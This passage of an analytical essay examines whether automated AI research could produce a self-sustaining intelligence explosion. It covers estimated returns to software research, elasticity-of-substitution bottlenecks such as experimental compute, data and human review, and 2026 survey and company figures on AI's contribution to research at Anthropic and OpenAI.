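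A return below 1 also makes new computers more valuable. If β is 0.75, the return is 0.8, and software efficiency eventually grows four times as fast as computing power. If a company added 20% more computing power every year, its software efficiency would eventually grow by 80% a year and its total research effort by 100%, all compounded continuously. Research effort would then be growing five times as fast as computing power, but this growth would not be self-sustaining, because it would slow if the company stopped buying computers.

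Ord points out that the equation describes an *efficiency* explosion, or a labour explosion, rather than Good's intelligence explosion. When A reaches 1,000, the computers run a thousand times as many researchers, but none is more intelligent than before. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because the machines could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was more useful. This is reasonable, but the equation also assumes that research needs only machine labour and that every improvement takes effect at once. Both assumptions make an explosion look easier than it would be.

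Bloom and colleagues' data imply returns of about 5 for chips, which is above the threshold, and about one-third for the American economy, which is below it. Neither figure applies to AI software, which would supply the machine researchers.

### Estimates of the return to software research

In steady growth, technology grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) estimate this return by comparing how quickly software has improved in several areas of machine learning and computer science with how quickly the number of human researchers in those areas has grown. They find that software has probably grown faster, which would put the return above 1. If so, AI systems that fully automated their own development could become dramatically more capable within months, even without more computing power.

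They also expect a large initial jump in the speed of progress. They argue that soon after AI systems can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more machine researchers than there are leading human ones. If λ is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in research effort immediately makes progress about sixteen times as fast. This jump happens whether or not the return is above 1, but the return determines whether progress then accelerates further or gradually slows from the new, higher speed.

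One measure of progress in algorithms suggests a high return. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model of a given ability by a factor of about three every year. By that measure, the return is above 1 unless research effort also triples every year, and no field can triple its staff every year for long.

But staff may be the wrong measure of research input. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, according to the same two authors. If research input grew at that rate, a threefold annual gain in efficiency would imply a return of only about 0.7. This calculation is too crude to be an estimate, since the largest training runs aren't the same as research experiments, and AI research uses both people and computers. But it shows that the choice of input can move the answer across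 the threshold. Eth and Davidson count limited computing power for experiments and the months it takes to train each new system among the major obstacles to their scenario, though they think there are plausible ways round both.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call the simple ratio of growth rates the "naive" method and say that it gives only rough estimates. The ratio equals the return only once growth has become steady. If the number of researchers in a field has recently jumped, its technology may not have caught up with the extra effort, and the ratio will be too low. If the number of researchers has recently stopped growing but past hiring is still speeding up progress, the ratio will be too high.

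Their most detailed software example is Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They measure its progress from 2013 to 2024 by how much less computing it needs to play equally well. Most gains are small and irregular, but efficiency jumped in 2020, when the developers added neural-network methods. A formula that assumes smooth growth would fit such a jump poorly, so the three researchers built statistical models that allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps.

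They estimate a return of 0.825 for computer chess, just below the threshold. For four other areas of software they give 90% ranges:

| Area | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Computer vision (recognizing what is in images) | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (how few trials a program needs to learn a task) | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 |
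| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the range for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1. The other ranges include both values that would produce an explosion and values that would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite this work to support their claim that doubling research effort generally more than doubles software performance. That claim is too confident given these ranges. Their overall conclusion, that a software feedback loop has a roughly even chance of speeding up AI progress, fits the ranges better.

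The computer vision range is the narrowest of the four, but its two ends still lead to very different outcomes. In the earlier example, with initial growth of 100% a year and λ at 0.6, efficiency at the bottom of the range rises about 47-fold in five years while its growth slows. At the top, efficiency becomes infinite in less than three years.

Erdil and colleagues doubt that better statistics can solve the underlying problems. Researchers often don't know which effort to count. For chess, they could count only the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow count usually grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, so it gives a lower estimate of the return. Ideas also spread between fields. The neural networks behind Stockfish's jump in 2020 grew out of decades of work outside the project,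 and a count of chess programmers would miss nearly all of it.

Bloom and his co-authors had the same difficulty. They wanted to study the falling price of light, which has a long data series, but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to the fall, and they couldn't assemble all the relevant research. They reported only the cases in which they felt most confident. Those cases are more reliable but may not be typical.

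Efficiency is also hard to measure because nobody observes it directly. Researchers have to infer it from a model, and their choice of model can change the history they get. The result also depends on the scale they choose. Chess programmers, for example, can describe the same progress as a rise in Elo or as a fall in the computing power needed for a given Elo, and the two scales give different returns. Erdil and his co-authors recommend using Jones's equation only with a measure that eventually grows exponentially when research effort does.

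The most worrying problem is that the model often fits the data about equally well with λ set to zero, which would mean that research effort has no effect on progress. Nobody believes this, but when effort and technology both rise fairly smoothly for a decade or two, it is hard to tell from the data how one depends on the other. Statisticians would learn more from a field whose research effort had suddenly doubled or halved, but there are few such fields.

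These estimates are all based on human researchers, and machines may differ from people. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers is really a fall in average ability, because the most able people enter research first. A copy of a machine researcher is as able as the original, so λ, and with it the return, could be higher for machines than for people. But a million copies of one program may have the same ideas and miss the same ones, which would lower λ. Nobody has yet measured the net effect.

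### Feedback through other technologies and through investment

All these calculations assume that AI research improves only software, with a fixed stock of computers. But better AI could also do research on chips, and the money it earned could buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects in a version of Jones's model with many sectors. Research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these technological and economic feedback loops exceeds the drag from ideas getting harder to find.

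Two technologies can accelerate each other's progress even when each would slow down if it relied only on its own improvements. In a simplified case, machines do all the research on software and chips, and the return to research is 0.7 for software and 0.5 for chips. Doubling all past research then gives 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and 0.5 doublings of computing power per chip. Total machine research effort is proportional to the product of the two, so it doubles 1.2 times, which is enough for progress to accelerate.

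If the return for chips is about 5, the chip loop would be strong enough without software, provided that denser chips gave proportionately more computing power. Solomonoff and Moravec built their early models on this kind of loop. It is slower than the software loop because a better chip design speeds up research only after someone builds a factory to make the chips and puts them into use.

Investment can also carry a loop over the threshold. In the earlier table, progress slowed when λ was 0.6 and β was 0.75. Suppose now that whenever the software gets 10% better, the company's extra revenue pays for about 5% more computing power. Research effort then rises with the power 1.5 of software efficiency, and the growth exponent becomes

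r = 1 + 1.5λ − β = 1.15

Growth now accelerates even though ideas are as hard to find as before, and the equation reaches infinity after six years and eight months. The acceleration depends on customers continuing to pay more for better software and on suppliers being able to deliver the additional computers promptly.

If machines could do all the other work in the economy as well, and they needed nothing in fixed supply, even a very low return to research would be enough to accelerate growth. Twice as many machines with unchanged technology would produce twice as much. If the extra research improved technology at all, output would more than double, so the economy would grow faster as it got larger. A model with steeply diminishing returns to research can therefore still produce explosive growth. But land, energy and raw materials are limited, and a shortage of any of them would weaken this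 effect.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation with settings that match recent trends in AI progress. When machines do all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if machines take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

The condition is more useful than the date. It shows why it is a mistake to ask only whether a single return is above 1, as some optimists and sceptics do, since a return of 0.8 in software can be enough if the other loops are strong. The six-year estimate depends on numbers nobody knows well, including the return to software research. Ord's work on generation times also suggests that a model in which feedback takes effect continuously will reach infinity too easily.

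### A century of technology in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how much machine researchers would speed up technology in general. They calculate how much additional research it would take to achieve a "century in a decade", meaning that technology improves as much in ten years as it would in a hundred at the recent pace.

They start with Jones's equation and use values from Bloom and his co-authors for the American economy, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 1.25% a year and is about three and a half times as good after a century.

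For progress to become ten times as fast immediately, research effort has to jump 21.5-fold, because some of the additional researchers duplicate one another's work. Ideas then become harder to find at ten times the previous rate, so effort has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. By the end of the decade, research effort must be about 600 times its starting level. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, the two authors find that it has to double roughly every year.

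They think AI could supply much more than that. They estimated in early 2025 that the total amount of thinking AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year. Each year, better software lets the same computers run about ten times as many copies of a system of given ability, and total computing power grows about 2.5-fold. The number of human researchers grows by about 4% a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario begins when AI systems do as much research as people do. They assume that companies can no longer increase the size of training runs and that no software feedback loop occurs. Each year, efficiency improves 2.5-fold and computing power doubles, so research effort grows fivefold, or about ten million-fold in a decade. They calculate that technology would become about 50 times as good, equal to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. Solving the equation directly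 gives a slightly lower figure, between 280 and 300 years.

The scenario requires a return to software research of about 0.57, which is below both 1 and the estimate for chess. At that return, efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year while computing power doubles. But computing power for research also has to double every year for ten years, a thousandfold increase that would require much more hardware and electricity.

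The value of λ is a weaker point in the argument. The American evidence covers a period when research effort rose about twentyfold, but the calculation extends it to a ten-million-fold rise. With so many researchers, almost all the work that can be done in parallel might already be under way, and the rest would have to wait for results. The two authors test a formula that allows for this, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, even if ideas never get harder to find. They admit that their case is no longer clear on this assumption.

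They also accept that slow experiments and scarce laboratory equipment would hold machine researchers back, but still expect a century's progress within a decade. One of their reasons is that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly while medicine or particle physics stood still. This supports their forecast if progress is measured by the number of important discoveries, but less so if it is measured by productivity, as in their estimate of β, because theorems don't raise an economy's output until someone applies them.

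Even if the calculation is right, technology in general would not accelerate by itself. Its return to research is only about 0.3, so it would grow much more slowly than the machine research effort behind it, just as it grew more slowly than human research effort in the twentieth century. At the end of the conservative decade, technology would be improving by about 50% a year. If research effort then stopped growing, that rate would halve within ten months and fall below 4% within ten years.

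## Human work, experiments and other inputs that could hold progress back

Most of the calculations so far assume that machines can do every part of research. If people must still do even a small part, the result changes completely.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Machines take over nine weeks of the work and finish it instantly, while people do the remaining week's work at the old speed. The project now takes one week, so research is ten times as fast. Improving the machines at their share of the work can't speed it up further, because people still need a week for theirs. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

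The limit on the speedup is 1 divided by the share of the work that people keep. Research can go at most 10 times as fast if they keep 10%, and 100 times as fast if they keep 1%. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% therefore raises the limit tenfold, as much as automating the first 90% did, and automating the last 1% removes the limit.

Research at ten times its usual speed would still be a huge change, but it would be a one-time increase. After research effort reaches its limit, better machines stop adding to it, while new ideas keep getting harder to find. The growth exponent falls back to 1 − β, its value for a constant team of human researchers, and progress slows from its new speed.

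### How well one input can replace another

Something else can often make up for at least part of the week of human work, though the tenfold limit assumes that nothing can. For example, a bakery whose machines analyse each test loaf more thoroughly may need fewer tastings to find a good recipe.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one input's price rises 1% relative to another's, a firm producing the same output at the lowest cost will use σ% more of the second input for each unit of the first. Suppose tasters' wages double and the price of machine analysis stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the bakery will use about 41% more analysis for each hour of tasting. With an elasticity of 2, it will use four times as much, and with an elasticity of zero, it won't change the proportions.

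The usual formula for research effort L from two inputs is

L = [w × M^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where M is machine labour, H is an input that stays fixed, such as human work, and w is the weight of machine labour. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, this becomes

L = 1 ÷ (½ ÷ M + ½ ÷ H)

If both inputs start at 1, research effort is also 1. Ten times as much machine labour raises it to 1.82, and a hundred times as much to 1.98. Even unlimited machine labour can only double it, because the half that depends on H never shrinks.

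Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates this ceiling for several elasticities, again with equal weights:

| Elasticity of substitution | Most that unlimited machine labour can multiply research effort by |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.87 | 102 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the fixed input limits the speedup, and how tightly depends on the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.5 rules out any dramatic speedup, while 0.91 allows a thousandfold speedup before progress hits the ceiling. Forethought reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy, mostly for labour and capital, correspond to ceilings on the speedup of between about 2 and 100 times.

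### Essential tasks and weak links

Economists had applied this reasoning to AI well before machines did much research. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest form of automation, a process that began more than 200 years ago and has since included electricity, combustion engines and semiconductors. Although machines took over one task after another, growth in the richest countries stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century.

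Their explanation builds on Baumol's cost disease. When machines make some tasks cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on those tasks and a larger share on the ones that haven't improved. Suppose an economy spends half its income on each kind of task, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If machines become a hundred times as productive at their tasks, those tasks shrink to 1% of spending. Doubling the machines' productivity again then raises total output by only 0.5%. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They apply this reasoning to producing ideas as well as goods, so the same effect could also limit an intelligence explosion.

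In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the unimproved tasks "weak links". A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive. Computers invert matrices (a standard operation on tables of numbers) almost instantly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If computing is 2% of a firm's costs and the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is 0.5, unlimited free computing raises the firm's output by only 2%.

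Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. He adds that although weak links delay the benefits, the dangers may come sooner because of them, since someone who wants to do harm only has to break one link.

How long the delay lasts depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the gains from automating a task build up over decades. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their estimates that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. However, Bayesian Investor (2026),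 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The blogger himself expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he expects automation to happen sooner.

The theory of weak links is a good explanation of why past automation didn't make growth explode. It is less useful for predicting the future, because it doesn't determine which tasks machines will be unable to do, or for how long.

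### Cheaper machines and more capable machines

The software calculations in the previous section treated a better AI system as a larger number of machine researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that this assumes enough researchers can make up for any difference in quality. On that assumption, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

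Tadepalli separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power. The number of human researchers and the computing power used to run AI on research tasks both stay fixed, and people move to the tasks that AI can't do.

The ceiling on research effort is then

number of human researchers ÷ (share of tasks only people can do)^(1/(1−σ))

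With an elasticity of zero and 10% of tasks left to people, this is the tenfold limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold, because extra machine work partly makes up for scarce human work. The table uses an elasticity of 0.5 and measures everything in multiples of the human research staff:

| Machine labour | Research effort if people keep 10% of tasks | Research effort if people keep 1% of tasks |
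|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 55 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 93 | 926 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 5,050 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 10,000 |

In the top row, making AI more capable achieves nothing because there is too little machine labour, and new tasks only spread it more thinly. In the middle column, making AI more efficient achieves less and less because people can't do their part of the work fast enough.

Self-sustaining acceleration therefore has two conditions, and good performance on one can't make up for failing the other. Suppose that when the technology level rises by 1%, efficiency rises by η% and the share of tasks only people can do falls by μ%. Growth keeps accelerating only if

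λ × η > β and λ × μ > (1 − σ) × β

The efficiency condition is the same as for full automation and requires a return to research above 1. The capability condition requires that each doubling of the total research done so far also more than doubles the ceiling set by human tasks.

Human researchers can become the limiting factor even while machines keep getting cheaper. For example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 produced an explosion when machines did everything. With those values, σ = 0.5, and technology measured by efficiency (so that η = 1), the first condition holds. But if μ is only 0.3, each doubling of efficiency cuts the human-only share by 19%. This raises the ceiling on research effort by 52%, which speeds up progress by 28% after accounting for duplicated research. The same doubling makes ideas 1.41 times harder to find. Once research effort is close to its ceiling, the growth rate therefore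 falls by about 9% with each doubling of efficiency, whereas under full automation it would rise by 7%.

Tadepalli estimates both conditions from recent data. The computing power needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4. Each doubling of past research has therefore produced roughly 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely enough to pass.

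Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so the capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. Tadepalli then removes the part of this progress that came from more computing power and estimates that each doubling of past research raises the human ceiling by 3.45 doublings, well above the threshold.

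All of these numbers are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them. In another 37% only efficiency fell short, and in 7% only capability did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion.

The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle also needs caution. The estimate ranks tasks only by how long they take a person and assumes that machines will master the short ones first. But choosing a promising research direction might take an expert ten minutes and still be beyond machines that can complete a week's worth of coding. If the remaining human tasks are hard for reasons other than length, a longer time horizon won't enable machines to do them, and capability could limit progress more than efficiency does. The model also never reaches full automation and, as Tadepalli acknowledges,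 leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers usually have to train a model to find out whether an idea works. A company with a million machine researchers and a fixed stock of chips might have far more ideas than it could test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that whether software progress can accelerate by itself depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers' work and experimental compute. If it is above 1, λ only has to exceed β, as in the simple model. If it is below 1, β has to be negative, in which case a constant human team would have been enough for an explosion. If it is exactly 1, each input counts in proportion to its weight. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight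 of about two-thirds. Researchers' work then has a weight of about one-third, which divides the effective return to research by about three and puts it below the threshold.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from data on staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff in this period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

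They then counted experiments instead of computing power. Testing an idea may require a model nearly as large as the company's best one, and the best models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but they could not statistically distinguish the estimate from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers contribute nothing without a matching number of experiments.

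The two estimates conflict because they rest on different interpretations of why the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, the companies were choosing to use it in place of people, but if experiments were getting more expensive, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

We can't tell from the data which interpretation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate is also uncertain, since it fell to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would cap research effort at roughly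 300 times its original level, compared with no cap at 2.58 and no speedup at zero.

The best argument that companies can work around limited compute is that research needs experiments, and compute is only a means to run them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Forethought makes this argument and responds to the objection that only experiments near the scale of the largest training runs count. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. Algorithmic progress didn't slow, as it should have if those experiments were essential.

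This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence against one somewhat below 1. The number of researchers grew quickly in the same years, which could have made up for part of the shortage.

Progress may also depend on scale in a way that more experiments can't fix. Tadepalli describes a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old types of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of model size. The rest came from changes that help large models more than small ones. If that is how algorithms generally work, a company that stopped buying chips would eventually have better algorithms than it had the chips to use. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest more hopefully that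 researchers looked for algorithms that suit large models because they expected to have ever more compute, and that they would look for different ones if the supply were fixed.

Forethought also argues that economists' estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The estimates also cover only increases in the number of workers, not in their intelligence or speed of thought. Forethought guesses that the elasticity is between 0.83 and 1, which would let an explosion begin but might stop it later. It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year. Whitfill has likewise suggested that the elasticity might fall over time, so that progress accelerates for a while and then slows down.

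### Data

An AI system needs examples to learn from, and better algorithms may not help if good examples run out. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Companies learned to filter the text they collect from the web, and later paid for carefully made training material. Filtering can remove bad text only once, so the improvement from it should end.

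One reply is that machines can help produce the later kind of data. Much recent training happens in practice environments, where a system attempts tasks and gets a score, and AI systems could design more of these. A second reply draws on another paper that Cunningham and colleagues cite, which finds that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. Both replies are convincing for programming and mathematics, where a computer can mark the answers. They are less convincing for tasks such as running a company, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was good.

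### Waiting for experiments to finish

Some experiments take a fixed amount of time. A wheat breeder has to wait for the harvest, and a trial that measures whether patients survive five years lasts at least five years.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates how much such delays matter. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the one for epidemics, that compares how much an improvement speeds up later research with how much harder further progress has become. If it is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. But when research is very fast, this growth can't exceed

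ln(reproduction number) ÷ length of the cycle

With a reproduction number of 2, the effect at most doubles every six months if a cycle takes six months, and every five years if a cycle takes five years, however much computing the machines do in between.

Machines could learn more from each cycle by running many experiments at once and using simulations to choose the best ones. This raises the reproduction number, but the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of that number. With the five-year cycle, an eightfold increase in the reproduction number, from 2 to 16, cuts the doubling time to a quarter, from five years to fifteen months. Researchers can also shorten the cycle by using early signs, such as whether a tumour shrinks in the first month, but only if those signs reliably predict the result they care about.

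Training a new AI system takes months, but Eth and Davidson suggest that more efficient algorithms could make training runs, like experiments, progressively shorter. So far, companies have mostly used efficiency gains, together with more chips, to train better models. A company could choose shorter runs instead, but it would give up some of the improvement from each one.

### Checking and approval

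People may also insist on checking what machines produce. In Burtsev's model, only part of the potential gain from a better AI system gets through review, testing and integration into the next system. Suppose the reproduction number would be 1.5 if all of the gain got through. If 80% does, the number is 1.2 and improvements still build on one another. If reviewers have more machine-written results than they can handle and only 60% gets through, the number is 0.9 and the feedback dies out.

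Burtsev points out that most of the gain can remain even if people stay involved. They could check a sample of results, approve plans instead of individual steps, or let other machines do a first review. Where a computer can verify a proof or measure a program's speed, one person can supervise a lot of work. But without a reliable test, faster approval may just mean that people understand less of what they approve, and the mistakes they miss can spoil later research.

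Political decisions can slow progress too. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also distinguish research that machines could do from research that companies hand over to machines, since regulation or slow adoption can keep people doing the work. Better technology may not remove these limits. A government can require human approval for each new AI system however good the machines become, although competition with other countries may make it reluctant to.

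### Spurts and stalls

Bottlenecks don't have to hold progress back from the start. Cunningham and colleagues show how it can accelerate for a time and then stall.

In their example, training a model requires two processes, and AI can improve only one. Suppose each uses half the computing power. If AI makes the process it can improve ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original computing power, so overall efficiency rises 1.82-fold. A hundredfold improvement raises it 1.98-fold, and no improvement to that process can more than double it. These are the same numbers as for an elasticity of 0.5, because the computing power used by the two processes adds up in the same way. Early on, progress might accelerate enough to look like the start of an explosion. It then stalls until AI learns to improve the other process.

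A spurt can also end because an algorithm approaches a natural limit. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, even perfect programs could only run twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may have much further to go.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where improvements are easy to test, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with the basic design of models, where each test is expensive. If so, AI may use up the easily tested improvements first. Progress might then come in spurts, each starting when machines master another part of the work. During a spurt, this pattern would be hard to tell from sustained acceleration. It could still carry technology a long way if the pauses were short.

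### Progress that stays narrow

AI could also become much better at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce goods and services. The feedback loop requires only the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while each improvement adds less than the last to AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy.

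They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, because algorithms have measurable goals and computers can test them quickly. The same is true of games, much of mathematics and most programming. AI might solve famous mathematical problems and find new materials by simulation while making slow progress in fields where success is harder to measure. This would fit Good's idea of machines that design better machines, but the machines wouldn't be ultraintelligent in his sense.

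Narrow progress could also stall if the next large improvement in AI requires a new idea about how machines should learn, because a system that excels at raising benchmark scores may never find it. But a search for higher scores might turn up an algorithm that learns from very few examples or keeps learning while it works. Machines could then learn tasks for which data are scarce, and narrow progress would quickly become broad.

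## Measurements of AI's contribution to AI research

If machines can take over research, the effect should show up first in AI research, where they already write most of the code at some companies. But those companies have also been adding people and chips very quickly. Any technology would improve fast under those conditions, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI progress no longer depends on adding human effort.

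### How fast the inputs have grown

Total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. They use the growth of the world's AI computing power, about 3.3-fold a year, as a stand-in for the growth of the companies' experimental compute. At threefold growth a year, AI companies increase their research effort 18-fold in less than three years, an increase that took chip makers about forty years.

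One measure of research effort combines people and computing power by weighting the growth of each by its share of research spending. If staff grows 2.5-fold a year, computing power grows 3.3-fold, and each accounts for half of spending, research effort grows about 2.9-fold a year. The true shares are poorly known. By one estimate, researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training a model. By another, OpenAI used 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

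Cunningham's group uses an estimate that AI software efficiency triples every year, meaning that training a system of a given ability takes a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. They assume that research effort also triples every year, which makes the return to research exactly 1, compared with about 5 for chips. So AI software doesn't clearly pass even the weakest test of separation, which is that technology grows faster than effort.

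Research effort has also become harder to measure since companies began using AI agents as researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have been 1% or less at the start of the year, and by the summer it may have been large. If so, research effort grew much faster in 2026 than the hiring figures suggest, and some of the year's progress came from that growth.

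### What one index point has to be worth

For progress to accelerate without more people or chips, each improvement in AI has to raise research effort enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next one. Cunningham and colleagues express this condition on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research group Epoch AI that combines the results of many AI tests. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two successive versions of Anthropic's model.

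Across past models, each doubling of training compute came with a gain of about 4.5 points. If more efficient software has the same effect as more computing power, doubling software efficiency is also worth about 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep growth from slowing. A 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, or raise it by about 15% per point, compounded continuously. Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

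Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not established that AI made programmers faster, and in one influential experiment it slowed them down. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

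The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the paper says. Respondents were judging their own productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, while the calculation uses a different model's score. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would give only 2% to 4% per point. METR has also suggested in a note that a gain of more than twofold is plausible for Anthropic's researchers.

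Even an accurate survey of how much AI raises researchers' productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because researchers' work is only one of the inputs. If pay is a third of the research budget and the experimental compute stays the same, making every researcher four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of about 1.6.

An average can also hide a recent change. Suppose Claude doubled its users' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9% per point, but the gain over the last four would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham's group thinks the gain per point has probably been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

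The threshold is about as uncertain as the estimate, because it depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing. The table applies the paper's formula to the estimates it lists, and assumes in every row that research effort triples each year:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 | 42% |
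| 2.5-fold | First stage of training, largest models | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | First stage of training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages | 2.1 | 7% |

The estimated gain of 9% is below the threshold in every row except the last. If the newest of these estimates is right and software efficiency grows tenfold a year, AI research may already have crossed the threshold.

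I think these numbers best support the paper's conclusion that the feedback was not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The most obvious errors in the 9% figure make it too high, and only one estimate of efficiency growth puts the threshold below it. But the survey data are from the spring of 2026, and staff and computing power have been growing so fast that the results could be out of date after half a year.

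### What the companies report

AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025, according to company figures cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. The company describes this as work that Claude "leads", and acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

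Neither percentage measures speed. By Amdahl's law, research would be only 1.35 times as fast if machines finished 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest. But machines also help with much of the rest. *2027*, in the personal newsletter therandomarchivist, reports that AI at least collaborated with the researchers on more than 90% of the tasks that Anthropic measured.

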